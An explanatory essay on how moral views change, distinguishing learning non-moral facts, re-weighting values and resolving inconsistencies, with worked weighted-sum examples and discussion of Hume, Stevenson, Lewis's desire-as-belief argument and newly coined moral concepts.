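# How Moral Values Change: Learning Facts, Re-weighting Values and Resolving Inconsistencies

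## The three processes and how they differ

Moral change is any shift in what people hold to be right or wrong, or in what they do about it. In the best-known cases, a society comes to condemn a practice it had accepted for generations, as Britain did with slavery in its colonies. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and historians all study such reversals, and they share the difficulty that the same reversal can come about in different ways. People may have learned something about the world, come to care about different things, or worked out what their existing values implied.

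For example, Ruth, Daniel and Mei all eat meat from factory farms, and within a year all three decide that doing so is wrong.

Ruth has always thought it wrong to make an animal suffer for a small convenience, but she assumed that pigs lived roughly as they do in picture books. Then she reads that the sows on the farm that produces her bacon spent months in stalls too narrow to turn round in, and she stops buying it. This is *model-updating*, a change of verdict that comes from new beliefs about non-moral facts. Ruth still cares about the same things, and just as much as before.

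Daniel worked in a poultry shed as a student and could describe the conditions better than most campaigners can, but they never bothered him much compared with the price of a chicken. After he became a father, they began to bother him. He had learned nothing new about hens, and nobody had pointed out a contradiction in his views. Animal suffering now counted for more with him. This is *value-updating*, a change in what a person cares about for its own sake, or in how much each such thing counts, that neither new facts nor inference can account for. The person's beliefs about the world stay fixed.

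Mei knows what Daniel knows and cares about animals as much as she ever did. She is denouncing a neighbour who shuts his dogs in crates when a friend asks what she had for lunch, which was pork. She looks for a difference between dogs and pigs that would justify treating them differently, but can't find one she believes in, so she gives up pork. This is *value-inference*, a change of verdict that comes from working out what one's existing values and beliefs imply, often by resolving a conflict among one's judgements. Philosophers call Mei's kind of comparison consistency reasoning. The facts she accepts and the values she started from stay fixed, and only her verdict on pigs changes, to match her verdict on dogs.

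An inconsistency is a reason to give up one of two judgements, but it does not by itself determine which. If Mei had been more confident that pork is fine than that crating dogs is cruel, she might instead have decided that the neighbour had done nothing wrong.

### Verdicts, final values and weights

A *verdict* is a person's overall moral judgement of an act or practice, such as "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong". People's behaviour can differ from their verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* illustrates this with factory farming: many people in Western societies find it hard to justify, but most still eat what it produces.

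A *final value* is something a person cares about for its own sake, and pleasure is the usual example. An *instrumental value* is something a person cares about because of what it leads to. Many things are both. *A Taxonomy of Possible Moral Changes* (2021), a blog post, gives the example of loving relationships, which people value for their own sake and for the security and health they bring.

Instrumental values shift whenever the relevant beliefs or circumstances do. *A Taxonomy of Possible Moral Changes* gives the example of literacy, which rose in the ranking of values when economies came to depend on knowledge. But if people prize literacy for the jobs it leads to, their final values haven't changed. They have noticed a change in the job market, which is model-updating, even if it might look like a change of values in a survey.

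A value's *weight* is how much it counts in a person's verdicts when their values conflict. In *Value uncertainty*, a forum post on the ways people can be unsure of their own values, a character called Dana wants to maximise welfare and also to respect people's rights absolutely. Her weights affect her choice only when these two values favour different acts.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that everyone has the same ten basic values and ranks them by importance. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that, on this view, no new values can appear and only the relative importance, or weight, of existing ones can change. *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (2020) similarly suggests that societies often differ less in which values they hold than in how they rank them. The definition of value-updating covers both shifts in weight and the gain or loss of a final value.

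A person can reverse a moral verdict without re-ranking their values. Ruth reversed her verdict on bacon while her ranking stayed the same, because the verdict also depended on a belief about pigs, and that belief was false. Her case is a counterexample for a reader who commented on *A Taxonomy of Possible Moral Changes* and could not see how anyone goes from permitting slavery to forbidding it without re-ranking their values.

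The line can be harder to see when the new fact concerns who or what has feelings. *Value uncertainty* also describes Betty, who does not value the wellbeing of octopuses but would if she knew more about their neurology and behaviour. Whether learning this would give her a new final value depends on what she already cared about. If she already cared about any creature that can suffer, she would only be learning that octopuses can suffer, and her case would be the same as Ruth's.

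### Hume and Stevenson

The idea that facts and values contribute separately to a moral judgement is much older than these labels. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason can influence conduct in only two ways. We can use it to learn that a fit object for a passion exists, or to discover causes and effects and so find out how to get what we want. He imagined a man who mistakes a foul-tasting fruit for a delicious one and then tries to reach it in the wrong way. Both are mistakes of fact, and nobody would think him wicked for either. Ruth's old belief about pigs is the same kind of mistake.

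In *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, Lee quotes the final paragraph of the section, which contains Hume's most famous remark on the subject. Hume objected that writers on morals slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", a writer who claims to deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind must explain how. The fact that sows cannot turn round in their stalls does not imply that eating bacon is wrong without a further premise, such as "it is wrong to make animals suffer for a small convenience". Ruth held that premise before she opened the article. Daniel, during his time in the poultry sheds, did not hold it firmly enough for the same article to have moved him.

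Facts still matter. In his later essay *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume gave reason a considerable share in praise and blame, because we praise many qualities for their usefulness and only reason can show us what effects they tend to have. He was more sceptical about comparison. He argued that a sapling that overtops and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent. Since we do not blame the sapling, he concluded that the wrongness of the murder cannot lie in the relation. If he was right, Mei's comparison of pigs with dogs has force only because she already disapproved of crating dogs.

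The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* notes that scholars still disagree about what Hume meant by his main claims about reason and morals, but the three processes do not depend on the answer. Someone who thinks there are moral facts can say that Daniel has come to see one. Van de Poel considers a view roughly like this, on which values are beliefs about what is good, so a change of values is a change of belief. The definition of model-updating is therefore limited to *non-moral* facts, and covers a new belief about how hens live but not one about how much hens matter.

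The American philosopher Charles Stevenson made a similar distinction about moral arguments in a 1941 essay, the first in his book *Facts and Values* (Stevenson 1963). Two people disagree *in belief* when they believe things that cannot both be true, as when doctors disagree about the cause of an illness. They disagree *in attitude* when one is for something and the other is against it, so that they cannot both be satisfied, as when friends want to dine at different restaurants. In each case, at least one of them must also want to change the other's mind. People can also disagree in belief about other people's attitudes. For example, two people who disagree about whether voters will favour a tax may feel the same about the tax themselves.

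Most moral arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union and a company argue over whether wages ought to rise. They disagree in attitude because one favors the rise and the other opposes it, and they may also disagree in belief about the cost of living or the firm's profits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes another of his examples, which shows how to distinguish the roles of belief and attitude. A chess expert uses a weak opening against a novice. If his beliefs about the opening stayed the same, a change in his desire to win might change whether he used it. A change in those beliefs might also do so if his desire to win stayed the same.

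A change of attitude isn't always value-updating, though, because attitudes often depend on beliefs, as Stevenson himself stressed. A child stops wanting to touch a live coal on coming to believe that it burns. The child's attitude to the coal reverses while its final values stay the same, as happened with Ruth's attitude to bacon. Value-updating corresponds to the remaining differences in attitude, which Stevenson described next. Two people could share all their beliefs, he wrote, having made no error of logic and overlooked no evidence, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social status. He called this a logical possibility and declined to guess how often it happens. Because his description rules out errors of logic as well as errors of fact, it excludes cases like Mei's as well as cases like Ruth's.

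### A person and a population

The changes described so far happen within one person. When historians say that a society changed its mind, they usually mean that the average view moved or that a practice ended. The average view can move even if no individual changes their mind.

In a hypothetical village of 100 adults, made up of four generations of 25 people each, older villagers are less likely than younger ones to condemn factory farming. Over twenty years, the oldest generation dies, a new one grows up, and nobody else changes their opinion.

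| Generation (25 people each) | Condemn it now | Condemn it in twenty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest | 5 | (dead) |
| Second oldest | 10 | 10 |
| Second youngest | 15 | 15 |
| Youngest | 20 | 20 |
| New adults | (not yet adults) | 20 |
| Whole village | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

The share of villagers who condemn the practice has risen by fifteen points, although no villager has changed their mind. This is *cohort replacement*, a change in a society's average view that happens because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought that most change in a society's values happens this way, because people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards. But Van de Poel cites studies in which adults' values appear to have shifted after migration, education, terrorist attacks or a financial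 crisis. Researchers have to work out case by case how much of a change is due to replacement.

Cohort replacement doesn't explain why the young villagers came to hold different views from their grandparents, so it isn't a fourth process. The young villagers may have grown up knowing more about farms, caring more about animals, or hearing the comparison with dogs often enough that it seemed obvious.

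The average view in a group can also stay the same while its members change their minds. If ten villagers turn against factory farming while ten others come to accept it, the average doesn't move, although twenty people have changed their views. A practice can also outlast the approval of the people who follow it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose work van de Poel discusses, gives the example of female genital cutting, which in most of the countries surveyed is more common than private support for it would suggest. Families go along with it because they believe that everyone else approves. Such a practice might end with little change in anyone's private views, once people found out what their neighbours really thought.

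### Change and progress

*Moral change* is any shift in moral views or practices, and *moral progress* is a shift for the better. We can describe how a society came to condemn something without judging the change, but we need a standard to call it progress. According to Van de Poel, a change in values may be progress, regress or morally neutral, or we may be too unsure of the right values to tell.

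Our present values are a tempting but bad standard for judging moral progress. *Whither Moral Progress?*, an online essay, makes this objection through a character called Subhan, who argues that if people measure progress by closeness to what they now believe, even a random walk will look like progress. Suppose a society's values move one step up or down at random each year for a hundred years. Their typical (root-mean-square) distance from the final position is ten steps at the start, five after seventy-five years and zero at the end. People living in the last year would see a century of steady progress toward the truth, even though every change was random.

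### What turns on the distinction

The most practical difference between the processes is in how to persuade people. In the wage dispute, Stevenson noted, the union will dismiss figures on what workers earned fifty years earlier because, though true, they are unlikely to change anyone's attitude. By the same test, facts about farms are relevant to people like Ruth but not to people like the younger Daniel, who already knew them. Someone in Mei's position needs a well-chosen comparison. When neither evidence nor reasoning settles a dispute, Stevenson thought, only nonrational methods such as moving oratory remain. He thought the hope that shared beliefs will always produce shared attitudes had no real support, but was a useful working assumption because it keeps people looking for the facts they disagree about.

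Each process also makes different later changes likely. Ruth would probably eat bacon again if it came from a farm that treated its pigs well, or if the article turned out to be false. Daniel's concern is more likely to spread to topics the article didn't cover, such as fishing or laboratory mice, and it might fade as he gets older. Mei will probably come to oppose other practices she can't morally distinguish from crating a dog, and she would return to her earlier view if someone showed her a difference she could accept.

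The three processes also differ in how far the new verdict can be trusted. Anyone who doubts Ruth's verdict can start by visiting the farm, but a visit won't show whether Daniel was right to begin caring more or had been right before. *Value uncertainty* lists some causes of value change that don't inspire much confidence, such as the example of high-status people and shifts in hormone levels. Mei may reason faultlessly and still reach a bad verdict if she should have given up the judgement about dogs that she chose to keep.

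## How to split a change of verdict into its parts

Ruth, Daniel and Mei each changed their minds for a single reason. Most people who turn against a practice have learned something about it, come to care more about those it harms, and thought harder about it, all within the same few years. To separate these contributions, it helps to write a verdict as a sum over the person's values:

V = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

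V is the verdict on a practice, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. The further V is from zero, the stronger the verdict. Each w is the weight of one final value, and each e is the effect the person expects the practice to have on that value, positive if the practice promotes it and negative if it damages it. Expected effects are weighted by probability. For example, if someone thinks a practice has a one in four chance of an effect of −0.8 and otherwise has no effect, the expected effect is −0.2.

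### A worked example

Clara lives in a country whose landowners use forced labour. She judges the system by two values, the welfare of the labourers (weight 0.4) and social order (weight 0.6). She thinks that the labourers suffer a little (−0.2) and that the system does a good deal to keep the peace (+0.5). Her verdict is 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.08 + 0.30 = +0.22, so she approves.

Then an inspector's report convinces her that overseers starve and beat the labourers, and she revises her estimate of the effect on their welfare to −0.8. With her old weights, this model-updating lowers her verdict to −0.32 + 0.30 = −0.02, so she narrowly disapproves.

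Suppose instead that Clara never sees the report, but comes to care more about the labourers and less about order, so that her weights become 0.7 for the labourers and 0.3 for order. This is value-updating. Her verdict is then −0.14 + 0.15 = +0.01, just short of disapproval. If she both reads the report and re-weights her values, her verdict is −0.56 + 0.15 = −0.41, which means she clearly condemns the practice.

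| Clara's weights (welfare, order) | Thinks the harm is slight (−0.2) | Thinks the harm is severe (−0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | +0.22 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | +0.01 | −0.41 |

### The part that belongs to neither facts nor weights

Clara's verdict falls by 0.63 from the top left of the table to the bottom right. New facts alone account for −0.24 of this and new weights alone for −0.21. The remaining −0.18 is the *interaction*, which equals the change in the weight of welfare multiplied by the change in the expected effect on welfare, 0.3 × (−0.6). It arises because bad news about the labourers lowers Clara's verdict more when she gives their welfare more weight.

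The same thing happens when a farmer makes a 10-by-10-metre field 2 metres longer and 2 metres wider. The extra length adds 20 square metres, the extra width adds 20, and the new corner adds 4. The corner would not exist without both changes, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

Dividing the interaction by the order of events assigns all of it to whichever change came second, even though it depends on both. If Clara read the report and then re-weighted her values, the facts account for −0.24 of the change in her verdict and the weights for −0.39. If she re-weighted first, the weights account for −0.21 and the facts for −0.42. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.33 for facts and −0.30 for weights, but averaging is a convention. The example shows only that new facts account for between 38 and 67 per cent of the change.

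The answer also depends on what we want to explain. The report alone would have turned Clara narrowly against forced labour, while the new weights alone would not have. The report is therefore enough to explain why she disapproves at all, but explaining why she disapproves so strongly also requires the new weights.

### Facts that have not reached the verdict

Clara might read the report, believe it all, and still tell a friend the next day that the system is good on the whole. Her weights and beliefs now support a verdict of −0.02, but the verdict she gives is still +0.22. When she later thinks it through and changes her answer, she closes the gap by value-inference, without learning anything new or re-weighting her values. Mei's verdict on pork had lagged behind her values in the same way.

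People therefore often need to draw inferences from new facts before they change a verdict. An interviewer who visited Clara the day after she read the report would find that her belief had changed but her verdict had not, and might wrongly conclude that the facts had made no difference.

This in-between state is easy to overlook because the standard formal models exclude it. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, traced changes of preference to changes in belief and changes in taste, and worked out the mathematics of the first. For example, someone who learns that red wine but not white lowers the risk of a heart attack may come to prefer red. But Bradley's model covers only the rational effects of learning, which follow from the new information and the person's existing beliefs, and it assumes the person has already worked these effects out.

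*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), a formal account of moral reasoning under limited time and computing power, gives an example of how much unfinished thinking can matter. A planner is choosing whom to sanction in a small online network to reduce polarisation. It can sanction two extremists, or the two extremists and the user who connects them to the moderates. It has an exact model of how polarisation and resentment spread, and of how to score the results. When it looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better (−0.088 against −0.297). When it looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning only the extremists scores better (−0.581 against −0.715), because resentment at the sanction spreads slowly through all of the connecting user's links. Both calculations use the same facts and values, so the verdict changes only because the longer one works out more of what they imply.

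Inference can also lead to unwelcome changes. After the report, Clara could keep her verdict of +0.22 and become consistent again by raising the weight of social order to about 0.78, or by persuading herself that forced labour does more for order than she had thought (+0.9 instead of +0.5).

*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) gives a simpler case. A diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To stay consistent she has to revise another preference too, and she can put Chinese at the top, put Afghan at the bottom, or reverse the whole order. Grüne-Yanoff recommends changing no more than necessary. That rules out the full reversal, which overturns all three of her pairwise comparisons. The other two options overturn two each, and consistency gives no reason to choose one over the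 other.

People sometimes resolve a conflict between a particular judgement and a general weight by changing the weight. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models a moral theory as a set of weighted principles for how much other people's welfare counts. A learner who gives outsiders little weight but grows fond of one has a feeling her weights cannot explain. In the model, she removes this inconsistency by giving the whole group more weight, and so comes to value people she has never met.

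### One verdict, many explanations

Clara's neighbour Edmund also approves of forced labour at +0.22. His weights are 0.7 for the labourers' welfare and 0.3 for order, but he believes the labourers gain slightly from the system (+0.1), as some defenders of colonial slavery claimed about slaves. His verdict is 0.07 + 0.15 = +0.22.

Clara and Edmund start with the same verdict. If both read the inspector's report and believe it, her verdict moves to −0.02 and his to −0.41. Edmund had cared more than Clara all along and had been wrong about the facts, but someone who saw only his sharp turn might think his values had changed.

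*Value uncertainty* describes inferring people's values from their behaviour as a curve-fitting problem, in which several sets of values fit the same behaviour. A man who keeps smoking may value cigarettes above extra years of life, or he may not know that smoking is likely to shorten his life.

Decision theorists have known a version of this problem since the early days of their field, when they hoped to infer people's beliefs from their bets. How much a person will pay for a ticket that wins if an event happens depends on how likely she thinks the event is, and also on how much the prize would be worth to her if it happened. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover, and to whom money would mean more if he did. Suppose she is indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 euros if he recovers and one that pays 100 euros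 if he does not. She must think his chance of recovery is one in two if money is worth the same to her either way, but one in three if it is worth twice as much to her when he is well, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1.

More bets would not help, because we cannot infer a person's probabilities and values separately from her choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) shows that we can replace her probabilities with almost any others and rescale the value of the prizes to compensate, without changing the expected value of any bet. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory was meant to extract beliefs from choices, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Clara's verdict on forced labour likewise depends on her weights multiplied by the effects she expects, so we cannot infer either one separately from the verdict.

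The difficulty is greatest for economists who accept only choices as evidence. Baccelli argued in an earlier paper that any complete solution requires preferences that go beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. Someone studying moral change can use these preferences, and can also ask Clara how badly she thinks the labourers suffer.

Her verdict may bias her answer, though. Tsakas cites studies in which people overestimated the chances of political events they wanted to happen. He proposes asking about something else instead. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and his wife never learns which he got. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she has no reason to care which he took, so her bets on that can be trusted. She might bet as if the chance that he had the drug were three in four if he recovers and one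 in three if he does not. She must then believe that he has a 60 per cent chance of recovery with the drug and a 20 per cent chance without it. A survey on a moral question might similarly ask about a fact that is linked to the harm, but where respondents don't mind what the answer is.

### A procedure for diagnosis

To find out which process changed someone's verdict, an interviewer needs to ask about more than the verdict, both before and after the change.

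1. Ask what the person thinks the practice does, separately from whether it is right.
2. Ask for a verdict on an invented practice whose effects the interviewer specifies. If it harms its victims by 0.5 and helps social order by 0.5, Clara's verdict is +0.10 and Edmund's is −0.20, which reveals their weights, because they can no longer differ about the facts.
3. Repeat both questions after the change. If the beliefs have moved and the verdict on the invented practice has not, the change was model-updating. If the verdict on the invented practice has moved and the beliefs have not, it was value-updating. If both have moved, expect an interaction.
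4. Work out what the person's weights and beliefs imply, and compare this with the verdict they give. If the two differed before the change and agree after it, although the weights and beliefs stayed the same, the person closed the gap by inference.
5. Use the weights to predict a verdict on some further practice, and check it.

The second and third steps rest on an idea of Bradley's. A guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat, calls to ask what is for dinner. The answer settles which wine to bring, but it changes neither conditional preference. More generally, when only a person's beliefs change, her preferences on a given supposition stay the same. In the table above, each column is a supposition about the harm, so new facts move Clara along a row and only new weights can move her down a column. The question for Clara has to be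 what she thinks now, supposing that the harm is severe, rather than how she would feel if she found out that it was, because finding out might change her in other ways. Bradley gives the example of a person who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by stepping on it.

Bradley also shows that learning is reversible if the person did not treat the evidence as absolutely certain. If Clara had only updated her beliefs, she should return to +0.22 when the inspector later confesses that he invented the report. If she returns only as far as +0.01, her weights have changed as well.

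The fifth step guards against explaining a verdict by choosing the weights afterwards. If the effects are −0.8 and +0.5, every verdict between those numbers fits some pair of weights that add up to one. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) address the same worry about their theory that preferences depend on whichever properties of the options motivate a person at the time. They reply that the theory becomes testable when combined with a hypothesis about which properties can motivate the person in which circumstances, or about how the person ranks combinations of them.

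### Whether re-weighting is learning in disguise

Many economists would say the bottom row of the table is unnecessary. In standard rational choice theory, a person's fundamental preferences never change. If Clara seems to care more about the labourers, she must have learned something about their lives. The assumption is simple, and it stops a theorist from inventing a change of taste whenever a prediction fails.

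The counterexamples in Dietrich and List's *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011) include a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a neighbour of another race. The second case is less clear, because the man also learns what his neighbour is like. Their better argument is that concerns can fade as well as grow. A poor man who becomes rich may stop caring about poverty without forgetting anything he knew about it.

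One can still redescribe such changes as learning, but only by assuming that the person has fixed preferences over a much finer set of outcomes, and some prior expectation of every one of them. On that assumption, nobody could come to care about something they had never thought of. Dietrich and List accept that the redescription works in some cases but doubt that it works in general.

Their model allows both kinds of change. New information alters the probabilities of outcomes, while a change without information alters which dimensions of the outcomes count for the person. A dimension that does not count has a weight of zero. The model is narrower than Clara's sum in this respect, because a concern either counts or doesn't, and its weight cannot rise from 0.4 to 0.7. To represent her change, the model would have to split welfare into several dimensions, such as hunger, injury and separation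 from family, and let more of them begin to count.

### Progress toward a fixed objective

By contrast, *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal and colleagues) assumes a fixed moral objective. It defines the *regret* of a way of reasoning as the value lost, measured by that objective, when the reasoner does not choose the best option. Moral progress then means reducing expected regret with the same amount of time and computing power. Two people with the same values and facts can therefore disagree, because one considers more of the people affected and the other traces the consequences further.

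Suppose that the correct weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and that the report is accurate. Allowing forced labour is then 0.02 worse than abolishing it, so Clara's old approval had a regret of 0.02. If the correct weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the regret was 0.41. In either case, reading the report removes all of the regret, because it makes her favour abolition. Re-weighting without the report removes none, because regret depends on what she would choose, not on how strongly she feels, and at +0.01 she would still allow the practice.

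A change of weights could lower regret in other cases, but only by bringing a person closer to weights already treated as correct in the theory. The definition can measure progress toward an objective but cannot help to choose one.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

The decimals in Clara's story are more exact than anything in a real mind. *Value uncertainty* expresses doubt that people have values neat enough to form a mathematical function at all. The procedure doesn't need such precision, because it mostly depends on whether an answer has moved and in which direction.

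A more serious question is whether values add up. Dietrich and List (2011) prove that an option's value is the sum of its values on each dimension that counts for the person, provided four conditions hold. First, the person is indifferent between options that differ in nothing they care about. Second, roughly, a new concern can change their preference between two options only if the options differ in that respect. Third, at least three dimensions can affect their preferences. Fourth, small differences between options never cause sudden jumps in preference. Clara has only two values, so the theorem does not imply that hers must add up, although her sum satisfies the first two conditions.

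Some moral judgements can't be reached by adding up separately weighted properties in this way. A surgeon's enjoyment of her work makes an operation slightly better, but a torturer's enjoyment of his makes the torture worse, so no single weight for enjoyment fits both. Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* allows for such cases. In its theory, people rank whole combinations of properties, so the effect of one property can depend on which others are present.

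Absolute prohibitions do not fit a weighted sum either, because a large enough benefit outweighs any harm. Even with the weights that led her to condemn forced labour at −0.41, Clara would approve of it again if it helped social order by 2 instead of 0.5, since −0.56 + 0.60 is +0.04. Someone who holds that nobody may ever own another person would not approve, however large the benefit. The theorem assumes there are no sudden jumps, which excludes such people. Kanwal and colleagues represent them by giving every forbidden act a value of minus infinity and ranking only the permitted acts by the usual sum.

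New facts can still change such a person's verdict. If he learns that the "contracts" binding the labourers are really bills of sale, his verdict drops from mild approval to minus infinity in one step, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the drop was due to the facts. He might also adopt or give up the prohibition without learning anything. That would be value-updating, but no finite change in a weight could represent it.

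## Changes that do not fit one process

Clara's change of verdict had several parts, but each was clearly a new belief, a new weight or an inference. Other changes are harder to classify because their parts are unclear. Someone who believes in moral facts may describe Daniel's new concern for hens as a discovery. A new word, a new picture of the world or a shocking experience can also seem to belong to two processes.

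### If there are moral facts

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, Daniel may have discovered that the suffering of hens matters more than he had believed.

Clara's re-weighting can easily be redescribed in this way. Suppose she believes that the labourers' welfare has a correct weight, and is at first sure it is 0.4. Later she thinks it equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7. If she judges by the average, she gives welfare a weight of 0.55, and her verdict on forced labour falls from +0.22 to about +0.12, even without the inspector's report. Someone who came to care more about the labourers, with no thought of a correct weight, could change their verdict by the same amount and give an interviewer the same answers.

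Anti-realists deny that there was anything for Daniel to discover. Many of them rely on a contrast between beliefs and desires, which *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) traces back to Hume and criticises. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, he has bought the wrong things. On the anti-realist reading, Daniel is like a shopper who adds an item to his list, because his earlier values weren't an inaccurate record of anything.

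### Lewis's argument against desires as beliefs

Daniel's change affected what he buys, so a realist who calls it a change of belief has to explain how beliefs about what is good can motivate people. In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), the philosopher David Lewis defended the Humean view that only desires move us. In his example, your department must hire either Neiss, an old friend of yours who is friendly and fair-minded, or Meane, who is neither friendly nor fair-minded but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, and this belief seems to have overruled your desires. Lewis replied that you also desire to hire the best candidate, and that this desire can move you even though it is "cold", meaning that you feel no enthusiasm for it.

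He then tried to show that a desire can't simply be a belief about what is good. He argued against the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good, with both measured from 0 to 1. His argument combined this thesis with the assumption that merely learning that something is true should not change how much she desires it.

Suppose Clara gives a probability of one half to the claim that forced labour will be abolished, and an independent probability of one half to the claim that abolition would be good. According to the thesis, her desire for abolition is also one half. An adviser she trusts completely then tells her that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out one of four equally likely possibilities, in which abolition does not happen and would not be good. Abolition is good in two of the remaining three, so her desire for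 it rises to two thirds. But if she then learned that abolition will happen, it would be good in only one of the two possibilities left, and her desire would fall back to one half. This contradicts the assumption that learning something will happen does not change how much one desires it. Such news is possible whenever someone is uncertain of both claims, so Lewis concluded that the thesis fails in all but trivial cases.

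Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the trouble comes from mixing two kinds of claim. They describe each possible world by its non-evaluative facts and its facts about value. If a person treats the two as independent and learns only non-evaluative facts, her beliefs about value do not change, and the thesis and Lewis's assumption both hold. The adviser's message is different because it links what will happen to what would be good. After hearing it, Clara has no reason to expect that news of abolition will leave her desire for it unchanged.

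Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject the assumption because people will give up less to bring something about once they know it is already true. They also reject the simple form of the thesis. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving either one would be good, and you want both saved about twice as much as you want one saved. But the probability that saving both would be good cannot be twice a probability that is already close to 1. If six friends fell overboard, then under the thesis you could be no more confident that saving any given one is good than that a die will land on six.

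A better version of the thesis must allow for degrees of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, which is how Clara arrived at 0.55. He thought both Humeans and their opponents could accept this. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) derived a difficulty for Broome's version similar to Lewis's. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that Broome's version is consistent with decision theory if the content of claims about value can vary.

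Hájek and Pettit had already explored a similar way around Lewis's proof in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004). If what "good" refers to depends partly on the state of mind of the person using the word, the claim that abolition is good changes as Clara changes, and the proof no longer applies. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since nothing would make such a shifting claim one about objective goodness. A realist about Daniel needs a different reply, because on the realist reading Daniel came to believe something about hens that had been true all along.

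Lewis's argument therefore fails to refute the realist reading, but that doesn't show that the reading is correct. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that even an anti-realist can accept a link between desires and beliefs about value, by taking "good" to mean "satisfies her considered desires". Realists need a different argument, such as Michael Huemer's argument that moral facts best explain the long liberal trend in people's values.

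Daniel's change counts as value-updating on either reading, because model-updating covers only *non-moral* facts. A realist can add that some value-updating is learning. Everyday words often combine factual description with moral judgment. If Clara says she learned that the overseers are cruel, an interviewer should ask what she now believes they do, since "cruel" both describes and condemns their conduct.

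### Old concepts and new ones

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks people can make moral progress with the concepts they already have. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she says that progress in belief means grasping those concepts more deeply, and progress in practice means building that understanding into conduct and institutions. She argues that an entirely new moral concept could never spread, because other people could not understand it. On her view, past societies went wrong because they refused to examine what they were doing, not because they lacked an idea nobody had thought of yet.

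If she is right, most moral change is value-inference. People who come to condemn the subordination of women are working out what their existing ideas of justice and dignity require. But people who examine a practice can also learn new facts about it. When a shareholder who has always avoided asking how his company runs its mines finally asks, he learns something about the mines. This is model-updating, even though he could have asked years earlier.

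The philosopher Matthew Congdon counters this view with a list of recently coined moral terms. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), he notes that the jurist Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" in 1942, that Caroline Bird and Pauline Leet coined "sexism" in the 1960s on the model of "racism", and that a women's discussion group in Ithaca, New York, coined "sexual harassment" in 1975. He argues that people often sense something morally important before they have words for it, and that finding the words can change moral life as well as describe it.

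Congdon gives an example in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an online discussion of his book. The title character of E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice* may come to understand what it means to write a love letter to another man only by writing one. The letter expresses his love and also helps to make it what it is. Congdon concludes that such changes are neither purely a matter of fitting the mind to the world nor purely a matter of fitting the world to the mind. He is still a realist, but he thinks objective values can have a history.

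The dates prove that the words are new, but people could object to the conduct without them. A secretary in 1970 whose boss demanded sex could already say that he was abusing his power. When women compared such experiences, they learned how common the demands were, which is model-updating. Some then saw that the demands were a form of unfair treatment at work, which they already condemned. This is value-inference. Others may have come to think that harassment wrongs a woman in a way that neither unfairness nor abuse of power captures. If no further fact or inference explains that view, they had acquired a new final value. Moody-Adams's argument doesn't rule this out, because a concept built by analogy with a familiar one, as "sexism" was, is not totally new.

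An interviewer can describe the conduct in older words to people who know the facts but have not learned the new term. If they condemn it as firmly as people who use the term do, their existing values were enough to reach that judgment. If they don't, they may lack the value or may not have thought the matter through, so the interviewer should also ask them to compare the conduct with wrongs they already recognise. The test becomes difficult decades later because almost everyone has grown up with the term.

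### When the old categories stop working

Values can also lose their influence because the worldview they depend on has changed. Richard Ngo discusses such cases in *Science-informed normativity* (2022), an essay about what happens when people restate their values using better concepts.

One of Ngo's examples is an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure and comes to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The egoist stops believing in a single future self and believes instead in future people who are partly him. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist would start to care somewhat about all of them, which brings him closer to a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's pleasure.

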